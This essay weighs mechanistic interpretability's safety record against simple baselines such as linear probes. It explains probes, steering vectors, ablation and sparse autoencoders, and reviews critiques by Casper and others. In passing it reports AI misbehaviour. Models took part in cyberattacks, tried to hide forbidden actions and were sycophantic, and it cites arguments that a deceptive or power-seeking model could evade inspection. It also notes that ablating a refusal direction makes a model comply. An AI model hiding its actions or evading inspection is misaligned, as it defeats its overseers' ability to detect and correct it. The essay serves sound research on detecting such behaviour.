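# Has mechanistic interpretability delivered for AI safety? Judging its track record against simple baselines

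## What mechanistic interpretability is and what it promised for safety

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal components and computations that cause its behaviour. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called parameters or weights, are learned by training on large amounts of data. Engineers design the training, but they do not write the rules the finished network uses to turn a question into an answer, and they almost never know those rules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, sets a demanding standard for understanding. Under its definition, people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its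 mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

Some interpretability researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees, and others ask which parts of an input mattered for one particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems, and the answers can be odd. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). It used a procedure built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers recognised the procedure only in retrospect.

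### Neurons, features and circuits

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. If the list has 4,000 numbers, the activation is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions.

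Some neurons in a network stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives a standard example of a neuron in an image network that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Nobody has found a property shared by cats and cars that would explain this. Because of polysemantic neurons, a list of neurons is a poor guide to what a network represents, and researchers can't simply label them one by one as they might have hoped.

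Most current work therefore looks for features, which are directions in the space of activations rather than single neurons. This approach is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the strength of a concept corresponds to how far the activation extends along that concept's direction, and that a combination of concepts corresponds to the sum of their directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that some concepts work this way, from a strong version, that all of them do. The weak version has good support, but several studies have found the strong one false for some models.

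Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons gain nothing from this code because they have only three pairs, but 100 neurons have 4,950. If a cat and a chair appear together, all three neurons fire, just as they would for a cat and some bread. This ambiguity is called interference. The hypothesis therefore requires features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so that few are active at once.

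A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one task. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a simple one in an image network. The neuron that detects cars combines input from neurons that detect wheels with information about whether the wheels are below the body and other visual signals.

### Four tools

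Write $x$ for an activation. A linear probe is a classifier that reads $x$ and estimates whether some property is present. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples (say, harmful and harmless requests), runs the model on each, records the activations, and fits a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes out near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for the rest. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe costs very little to train and to run. It detects a correlation, however: a high score means that the information is there to be read, and leaves open whether the model uses it.

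A steering vector changes behaviour instead of reading it. The commonest recipe takes the mean activation over examples that show a behaviour and subtracts the mean over examples that do not, then adds the result to the activation while the model runs:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network with three neurons whose average activation on texts about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Suppose the average on other texts is [0.1, 0, 0.35]. The difference is [0.7, 0, 0]. The third neuron is equally active on both sets of texts, so the subtraction removes it and leaves only the activation specific to cats.

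Ablation means removing something from the network to see what breaks. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the operation is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

which deletes the part of the activation that lies along $d$ and leaves everything else alone. If $d$ is the axis of one neuron, this sets that neuron to zero. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on $x'$ and compares the output with the original. If a model refuses harmful requests before the ablation and complies afterwards, the direction played a part in refusing. This is causal evidence of a kind that a probe cannot supply, although an activation with a piece missing may be one that the network never meets in ordinary use, and the damage can then exaggerate how much the piece mattered.

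All three tools can start from a concept that a person has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a second, smaller network, which learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone. An encoder first converts $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, none of them negative. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

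$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

averaged over many activations. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term charges for every active feature, so that the SAE explains each activation with as few as it can, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ closes a loophole, since the SAE could otherwise escape the charge by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

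The resulting dictionary of features has no labels, so researchers or a language model read the passages on which each feature fires most strongly and propose a name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested a handful of named features in Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. It checked whether the concept was present when the feature was active, and whether turning the feature up or down changed the model's behaviour accordingly. For the selected features, strong activations closely matched the proposed names. It was harder to measure whether a feature fires every time its concept appears. This matters for safety because a monitor can be right whenever it raises an alarm and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch.

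### From neurons to dictionaries

These methods grew out of work on visualizing image networks. In 2015 Google's DeepDream exaggerated whatever an image network found in a photograph. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented generated images of what each neuron in the classifier GoogLeNet detects, from edges, textures and patterns to parts of objects. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) examined how such neurons relate to what the network does in practice. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied the connections between neurons and reported meaningful algorithms in the weights. Their research programme rested on three claims, which Olah called features, circuits and universality: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect those features, and similar features and circuits recur in different models.

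Chris Olah and Amodei then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where from 2021 the work moved to language models. The team soon found mechanisms for copying text and matching patterns in a sequence, but also that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. To separate these, Anthropic's researchers applied SAEs to a single-layer language model in 2023. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Researchers have since traced how features influence one another in production models, and have trained models to translate activations into prose.

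### What the field promised

The safety argument for looking inside a model is that its answers are poor evidence of whether it deceives people, because a deceptive model would give reassuring ones. Amodei compares relying on them to finding out whether somebody is a terrorist by asking them. Inspecting the internal computation might avoid this problem, provided that deception leaves a trace there that people can recognise. Amodei applies similar reasoning to misuse. Companies now find jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) by chance, one at a time, whereas an inspector who could see inside the model might block them systematically and list the dangerous knowledge it holds. Sharkey and colleagues describe the field's aims more soberly. These include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their mechanisms, and predicting how they will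 act in untested situations.

These hopes cover three uses: detecting deception and other hidden tendencies, verifying that a model lacks them, and debugging a model that has misbehaved. Verification is by far the hardest, because it requires some assurance that the search would have found a problem if there were one, while detection only has to find one real instance. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned against reading much into this, since a model can know about lies without telling them.

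Amodei's essay contains the best-known version of the promise. He describes the goal as an MRI for AI, a scan with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks and much else. Developers would scan a model, try to fix any problems with further training and scan it again. Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that an MRI reliable enough for even very advanced AI would exist within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. He thought the work was urgent because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the MRI was ready.

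In the essay, Amodei concedes a gap "from abstract theory to practical value". He guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, while Anthropic had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The 30 million figure is generous because it counts every entry in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues reported that roughly 65% of those entries never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

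Anthropic's later statements are narrower. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic promised that its assessments of Claude's behaviour would incorporate interpretability findings and that it would check its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. The target date was 1 October 2026. In a 19 October update, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of these assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks, included interpretability evidence. The tests on misaligned models had been less extensive than planned. Anthropic also retired the broader alignment goal that included these commitments, saying it wanted to reconsider which goals work best. The roadmap now has no dated target for interpretability.

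The change of aim is clearest in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (3 December 2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to pursue a long-term agenda of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and that it now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have taken part in real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to work out why. Another is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continues, reading a model's output will catch less and the need for tools that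 read its activations will grow, but this isn't evidence that such tools work.

### What counts as a track record

In the dispute over mechanistic interpretability, a track record means results on tasks that somebody needs done, compared with the results of existing methods. Some impressive work doesn't meet this definition. The discovery that a network uses a Fourier method for modular addition correctly explains how that network works, but nobody needed it to make an AI system safer. Finding a feature that fires on text about deception reveals something about the model's representations, but it enters the record only once somebody uses the feature to catch a model lying. It counts in the field's favour if it does so better or more cheaply than a linear probe or a person reading the transcript. A method's appearance in a system card shows that a company uses it, which is weaker evidence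 than showing that it found something other tests had missed.

Part of the field has adopted a similar standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, reports that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to directly solve problems on the way to safe advanced AI and to measure its progress empirically.

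Whether mechanistic interpretability has delivered depends partly on whether probes count as part of it. Sharkey and colleagues include work with probes, because probes are used to find a model's internal representations of a concept. Critics tend to treat probes as the simple baseline that the field's more elaborate tools have to beat. When a probe outperforms a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the two sides can therefore accept the same results and still disagree about whether interpretability succeeded. For anyone deciding what to build or fund, it is more useful to compare particular tools and ask whether training an SAE with millions of features, or tracing a circuit by hand, achieved anything that a probe trained on a few hundred labelled examples would not have.

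## What critics say the record shows

Critics were comparing mechanistic interpretability with simpler methods well before anyone applied SAEs to a commercial model. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who worked on interpretability and adversarial attacks, published a series of posts on the field's failings. Filan (2023), who interviewed him on a podcast that spring, introduced him as co-developer of a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are behaviours someone has deliberately hidden in a network. Casper described the field's research as valuable and as a foundation of his own thinking. But he held that the point of interpretability tools is to find faults in AI systems, above all hidden ones, and that mechanistic work had given engineers nothing they would choose for that job.

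### Casper's four charges

Casper accused researchers of cherry-picking their examples. Google's 2017 article on feature visualization presented strikingly clear images of what neurons detect, but when he looked at random images in OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of such visualizations, he found the typical one much harder to read. He also objected that Olah and colleagues, who reported circuits in *Zoom In*, did not correct for how many combinations of neurons and weights they had examined. A large network contains an enormous number of these combinations, and anyone who looks through many of them will find some that seem to make sense by luck.

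Casper also objected that researchers worked on toy models and toy tasks. The best-known studies explained how networks detect curves, copy repeated text, do modular addition or pick the right name to finish a sentence. A person could guess the solution to each of these in advance. Casper argued that success on such tasks gives little reason to expect success on the problems engineers use deep learning for, which nobody knows how to program.

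Casper's criticism about human effort follows from this. Somebody has to think of a mechanism before anyone can test it, and in these studies experts did this by hand on tasks where it was easy. Casper concluded that automating this step was the only mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise. One commenter thought this too strict, arguing that people could keep contributing as long as their labour grew very slowly with the size of the network, for instance with its logarithm. Going from a million parameters to a trillion would then only double the work. Casper worried that people had discussed automation for years with little to show for it.

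The remaining charge was that the field had produced no competitive tools. Casper asked his readers how impressed they would be if mechanistic interpretability researchers announced that they had studied circuits and managed to:

- take apart an image generator and use what they learned to control its pictures;
- find and remove the neurons behind a network's biases and its weakness to adversarial inputs;
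- identify and label the kinds of input on which a network tends to fail;
- debug a model for a high-stakes task until it made far fewer errors;
- find hundreds of ways to fool an image classifier by pasting one picture onto another;
- rediscover Trojans hidden in a network.

Other researchers had already done all of these things with other methods. Casper concluded that nobody should judge mechanistic work more leniently than other work.

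The list is less damaging than it looks, as one of the field's harsher critics inadvertently showed. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) examined whether the papers behind several of the items would reduce risk. The high-stakes example came from Redwood Research, a safety organisation that trained a classifier to catch passages of text in which somebody gets hurt. Redwood cut the share of such passages that the classifier missed from 2.5% to 0.003% on ordinary data. But people using a tool built to attack the classifier needed 26 minutes to find a passage that fooled it, up from 13. Redwood had hoped to slow them by many orders of magnitude, and Segerie counted the project as rather a negative result.

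In the image-generator study, researchers marked the trees in generated pictures of churches, found the units most responsible for them and switched those units off, which made the trees disappear. Mechanistic interpretability, as usually defined, includes this kind of work, as well as finding and removing the neurons behind a bias, so it is hard to count either as an alternative to it. Casper's list therefore supports the claim that by early 2023 the researchers who traced circuits had not produced such results, though others who worked on the insides of networks had. That is a narrower claim than the one readers tend to take from the list.

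### Easy cases and small cases

People often confuse the toy-model criticism with the streetlight effect. The toy-model criticism is that a network is so small, or its task so simple, that explaining it teaches little about large models doing difficult things. The streetlight effect occurs when researchers choose the neuron, task or circuit that is easiest to explain and then treat their success as typical. It is named after an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else.

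A study can avoid the criticism that it uses a toy model and still be open to the streetlight criticism, that researchers choose tasks because they are convenient to study, or the reverse. Google DeepMind analyzed circuits in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but critics can still ask whether the researchers picked the task for convenience. Casper published a challenge with his posts that invited researchers to work out, from the internals of two small networks alone, the rule behind the labels on the training data. These networks were toys, but the researchers could not choose an easy rule. Using larger models addresses the first criticism, while addressing the second requires somebody else, or chance, to choose what the researcher has to explain.

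Charbel-Raphaël made the streetlight charge about induction heads, components that copy a pattern from earlier in the text, which he wrote that researchers studied "because they were easy to study". In a reply to his post, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a standard that would prevent this. Researchers should almost always be able to explain a randomly chosen part of a model well enough to account for 90% of its training. Roughly, a model rebuilt from the explanation should work as well as one trained with 90% of the computing power. Greenblatt thought the field was very far from this. Even for hand-picked parts, he said, the published explanations usually recovered less performance than a far smaller model would deliver. The careful work on curve detectors explained about half of the loss (the error that training reduces). He guessed that this amounted to well under 10% on his measure, because the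 last improvements in a model take the most computing power.

Defenders answer that exploratory science has to start with simple cases. Richard Ngo, another respondent, compared the critics to people who might have asked Galileo to justify astronomy by its practical uses, and said that breakthroughs open up possibilities nobody can foresee. Casper did not object to exploratory work itself. In reply to a similar objection, he said that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that six years of research on circuits showed no clear trend in that direction. Ngo's reply is a fair answer to the toy-model charge, since small systems have often taught scientists about large ones. It is a weaker answer to the streetlight charge, because a simple case is informative only if the hard cases resemble it, and researchers who chose a case because it was tractable have some reason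 to doubt that.

A more recent defence of interpretability, the Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that contests against black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, select for the wrong work. Interpretability researchers spend extra effort looking inside the model and then compete with people who don't, so the projects that survive are those that did well enough in the contests, whether or not they produced any understanding. This is a reason to value understanding separately, but somebody who has to decide whether a model is safe to release still needs to know which tool finds more problems.

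### The older experiments

Critics also rely on experiments, most of them on image networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the synthetic images that Google's researchers had used to show what a unit in GoogLeNet detects. Participants saw reference images for one unit, then chose which of two photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. With synthetic reference images, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they scored 92%, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a further experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images.

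The comparison favoured photographs in one respect, since participants were judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want to know how networks behave on natural inputs. They also chose the most and least activating images as queries, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. The synthetic images worked, but photographs, an existing method that takes almost no compute, worked better.

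The same experiment weakens the cherry-picking charge. Borowski and colleagues found that participants scored only slightly higher on units the field had picked for their clarity than on units chosen at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. This evidence is weak and comes from a small group, but it is the only direct check here on whether selection had made these visualizations look more useful than they were.

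Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and drew the map again after each step. A map that explains the trained network ought to change as the network turns into noise. The results depended on the method:

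| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Guided Backprop, Guided GradCAM | No change, however much of the network they randomised |
| Plain gradients, GradCAM | Clear change |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The outline of the object stayed visible, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once |

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the answers. Guided Backprop still produced maps that would look plausible to an analyst. The researchers also found that an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no information from the network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, so part of what had persuaded people was the outline of the object in the photograph.

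Accounts of this experiment often generalize too far. Charbel-Raphaël took it to show that most such techniques are misleading, although two methods failed, two passed and the others gave mixed results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the images in the test. Guided Backprop passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Results about saliency maps are in any case weak evidence against mechanistic interpretability, because the maps relate one decision to parts of its input without identifying the components that produced it.

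The third experiment is on a language model and is closer to current practice. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 paper on BERT, which Google released in 2018. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a convincing pattern in them. When they repeated the search in a different collection of text, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. Researchers now call this an interpretability illusion.

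In the image experiment, examples beat the synthetic images, but Borowski and colleagues drew the reference and test photographs from the same dataset, so participants never had to cope with a change of data. The BERT result suggests that a label based on top examples may hold only for the dataset that supplied them. SAE features are also named from top examples, so the same mistake could go unnoticed unless somebody tests the names on other text.

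### The case against the theories of impact

In an August 2023 post, Charbel-Raphaël questioned whether interpretability would reduce risk even if it made progress. He criticized the field's "theories of impact", or accounts of how a line of research leads to a safer world. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the field, had listed 20 of them. Charbel-Raphaël's general objection was that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. He expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, its researchers would have done so by prompting the model.

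His more specific arguments concern deception. One hope was to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones, a plan that Nanda called enumerative safety. Charbel-Raphaël replied that features are not dangerous by themselves. A feature that responds to guns may only help a model recognise them. He argued that a model is dangerous because of abilities such as hacking, which draw on many harmless parts, and that removing those parts would make the model less useful.

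He also quoted an argument by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that a dangerous model may have no plan for an inspector to find. A cleaning robot in a factory doesn't need to work out what it would do in a jungle. Likewise, a model that would seize power if it had the chance may not be thinking about power when it is inspected, so an inspector who reads its activations correctly would see nothing wrong. This is a serious objection to using interpretability to verify that a model is safe, but it matters less to an investigator who already has a transcript of bad behaviour and wants to know what caused it.

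Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that he saw interpretability as a bet on new abilities that other alignment methods could use. For example, AI systems that argue against each other could check what their opponents were "thinking" as well as what they claimed. He was already less excited about analysing circuits for algorithmic tasks by hand, and more interested in practical tasks, because people who have misunderstood the model will fail at them. He thus conceded much of the criticism about toy models. Abram Demski, also replying, thought that much of the post amounted to calling existing work unimpressive, and that the answer was to do better work.

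Around the start of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed which of his claims had held up. He withdrew his warning that successful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish and admitted that SAEs had worked better than he expected. He also now found it slightly too strong to say that auditing for deception was out of reach, though the first major audits had come from prompting and behavioural tests. He largely stood by his central criticism, and could not name a mechanistic technique that outperformed classical methods at anything outside interpretability except toy tasks. He mentioned one possible exception, a firm called Sieve that claimed to control a model more precisely with SAEs than with prompts or fine-tuning, but allowed that this might be a toy example too.

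### Complexity, compression and returns

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was "on the right track". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published their essay the following month, partly in answer to him. They mainly argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which countless components interact through weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either. For example, a driver can seldom say why they took one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to them that the overall organisation matters more than any one part.

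Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on understanding those. The comparison with the weather is also weaker than it seems. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have a theory of pressure, temperature and moisture that works without them, and nobody yet has an equivalent theory of language models.

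Hendrycks and Hiscott make a sharper argument about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but they think an explanation useful to a person would have to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model in the first place. Some researchers dispute that the explanation has to be that short. Greenblatt imagined one perhaps a thousand times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would still be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, so people would query it for answers to particular questions instead of reading it through. Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte means shrinking it a billion times, so the two sides differ by a factor of about a million on how short an explanation needs to be.

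The essay's point about edge cases is a stronger objection. Any summary drops exceptions, and AI systems are often most dangerous in the exceptional cases. An explanation that accounts for 99% of a model's behaviour could leave out the one situation in which the model does something terrible. Longer explanations reduce this problem, but they don't guarantee that nothing dangerous is left out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the returns from interpretability over the past decade have been "roughly nonexistent". They list feature visualizations, saliency maps, the BERT neuron, the Chinchilla circuit and SAEs as methods or findings that caused excitement and then disappointed. They date the saliency experiment to 2020, although Adebayo and colleagues first posted it in October 2018, and they overgeneralize by writing as if all saliency maps had failed. They also leave out attribution graphs,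 which show how a model's features influence one another, although Anthropic had published graphs of a production model in March 2025. Their best and most recent evidence is Google DeepMind's finding that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe DeepMind's response differently in the two editions of their article. The newsletter edition says that DeepMind was giving lower priority to its work on mechanistic interpretability. The website edition, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), says that its researchers were giving lower priority to SAEs, their leading approach within the field. The website wording is accurate. A later paragraph in both editions applies the decision to SAEs, and DeepMind still had a mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic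 Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new direction. The difference matters because abandoning the field would have been a judgment on all of mechanistic interpretability, whereas a healthy research team should drop a tool that disappoints.

Hendrycks also has a stake in the alternative that the essay recommends as the better way forward. He co-developed representation engineering (RepE), which starts from activation patterns across a whole layer instead of from neurons or circuits. He and Hiscott disclose this, writing that "we have used RepE" to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. This doesn't make their criticism wrong, but the method they favour should be held to the same sceptical standard. They also aren't rejecting all work on model internals, since representation engineering involves reading and changing them too.

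### What interpretability has improved

Potts, of Stanford University, rejected the claim that interpretability had led to no improvements and gave examples. The table sorts the main ones by type of improvement.

| What researchers studied | What Potts says came of it | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| What image networks respond to (2013) | A classifier with the best results on ImageNet, a standard image test | Capability |
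| Induction heads | Better state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models | Capability |
| Register tokens, extra slots in a network's input | Better image transformers | Capability |
| Unusual values in attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another | Many basic improvements to networks | Capability |
| How networks represent the position of a word | Models that can handle much longer texts | Capability |
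| Causal abstraction, a way of matching a network's parts to the steps of an algorithm | Better steering of language models | Control, useful for safety or for anything else |

Five of Potts's six examples made models more capable. The sixth could help with safety, but he does not cite a case of anyone using it to prevent harm. His examples also stretch the definition of the field. He grants that some of the work on attention was free-form and ad hoc, and describes the work on word positions as interpretability "in a broad sense". If every careful study of why a network misbehaves counts as interpretability, the field has contributed a great deal to AI, but much of that credit belongs to ordinary debugging. Potts answers the charge, which Casper had also made, that analysis never leads to better models, but he doesn't answer the charge about safety. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël had counted such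 capability gains as a possible harm.

On safety, Potts agrees with the critics. "I still don't have a success story to point to here," he wrote in August 2025. He thinks the gains so far have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, none of this involved analysing the model's circuits or activations.

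Potts also considered what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. In the near term, he would spend the most on adversarial testing, using large teams of people and AI systems to look for weaknesses, and he would rely on that testing for his core assessment. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail once the stakes are higher and models operate in more adversarial settings.

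## How to set up a fair comparison

An interpretability tool can work and still be the wrong choice. When a researcher amplifies one feature in a model and its behaviour changes as expected, an engineer still needs to know whether a prompt would have done the same, what resources it took to find the feature, and how often the method fails. A fair comparison takes five steps, and skipping any of them leads to a particular kind of error.

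### Five steps

The researcher starts by choosing the task and the measure of success before seeing any results. After a study of how a language model chooses between "a" and "an", Casper, commenting as scasper, asked why the researchers had picked that choice instead of, say, "this" and "that". He thought such a convenient task could be the product of p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. If someone tries a useless tool on 20 tasks, with a 5% chance of a lucky success on each, the chance of at least one success is 64%. Readers should suspect p-hacking when a task suits the tool oddly well and nobody mentions the tasks that failed. If they are right, the effect will shrink on tasks that somebody else chooses.

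A fair comparison also depends on the kind of task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Neel Nanda says that SAEs are "pretty great" at suggesting explanations for behaviour that nobody expected. He says they do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. If a team decides which of these tasks it was testing only after seeing the results, it can make the same SAE look like a success or a failure.

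The next step is to pick the strongest simple baseline. For detecting something, this is usually a linear probe, or a person or model reading the output. For changing behaviour, it is a better prompt or fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of what it should do). Without a baseline, a tool gets credit for what engineers could already do. When a reader asked Casper whether steering Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features counted as a practical task, he replied that Anthropic had not compared it with any existing way to make specific changes to a model.

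A weak baseline is harder to spot than a missing one. The usual sign is that researchers tried dozens of settings for their own tool and only one for the baseline. Trying more settings raises the best score by luck alone. If 20 settings are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point (one standard deviation), the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Both methods therefore need the same number of attempts, and researchers should compute the final scores on data they did not use for tuning.

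Labour and compute belong in the comparison as well. An SAE costs a great deal to train, and a probe costs almost nothing, but one SAE can serve many tasks. Let $C$ be the cost of training the SAE, $c_S$ the cost of finding and checking the right feature for one task, and $c_P$ the cost of labelling examples and training a probe for that task. The SAE is cheaper overall only if people use it for more than

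$$n = \frac{C}{c_P - c_S}$$

tasks, and it is never cheaper if $c_S$ is as large as $c_P$. For example, if training costs the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work and each task saves 2 hours, the SAE pays for itself after 500 tasks. Casper conceded that the initial outlay makes a fair comparison with other editing methods difficult, but he didn't think this removed the need for one. Researchers who leave out costs can make an expensive tool look equal to a cheap one. The sign is a table of accuracies with no mention of hours, labels or compute, or an expert who picked the best features by hand while the baseline ran automatically.

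A control is a version of the tool that cannot have learned what the researcher claims it learned. It might read a network with random weights or push the activations in a random direction. Without a control, researchers can mistake a property of the data or the test for a discovery about the model. For example, Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, produced images much like some saliency maps. Steering also needs a control, because any large enough push to the activations will change what a model writes. A random push of the same size shows how much of the change is unrelated to the intended concept. If the score barely falls when the control replaces the tool, little of the score comes from what the tool learned.

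Finally, the researcher reports the average case and how much the results vary. Templeton and colleagues began their analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet with four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They said they chose these because they were straightforward to interpret, not because they were representative, and they tested randomly sampled features separately. That is good practice, but readers mostly remember the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Reporting only the best cases leads readers to expect the same quality everywhere. This error shows when a paper gives striking examples without saying how many candidates the researchers looked at, or when scores drop on a random sample.

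### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published its SAE work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper posted ten predictions about what the paper would contain. He expected it to repeat things researchers had already done with SAEs, and thought it unlikely to show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. The full list is on the page for the Manifold play-money prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Casper gave the paper $1-p$ points for each prediction that came true and $-p$ points for each that did not, where $p$ is the probability he had assigned.

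| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look at the inputs that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats cheap methods such as LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights | 20% | No | −0.20 |
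| A model running through its SAE does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which could remove hidden abilities | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that did not appear in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Using the SAE to flag abnormal inputs without examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Making the model more robust by training it against disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
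| Making arbitrary edits to the model, without choosing ones that suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |
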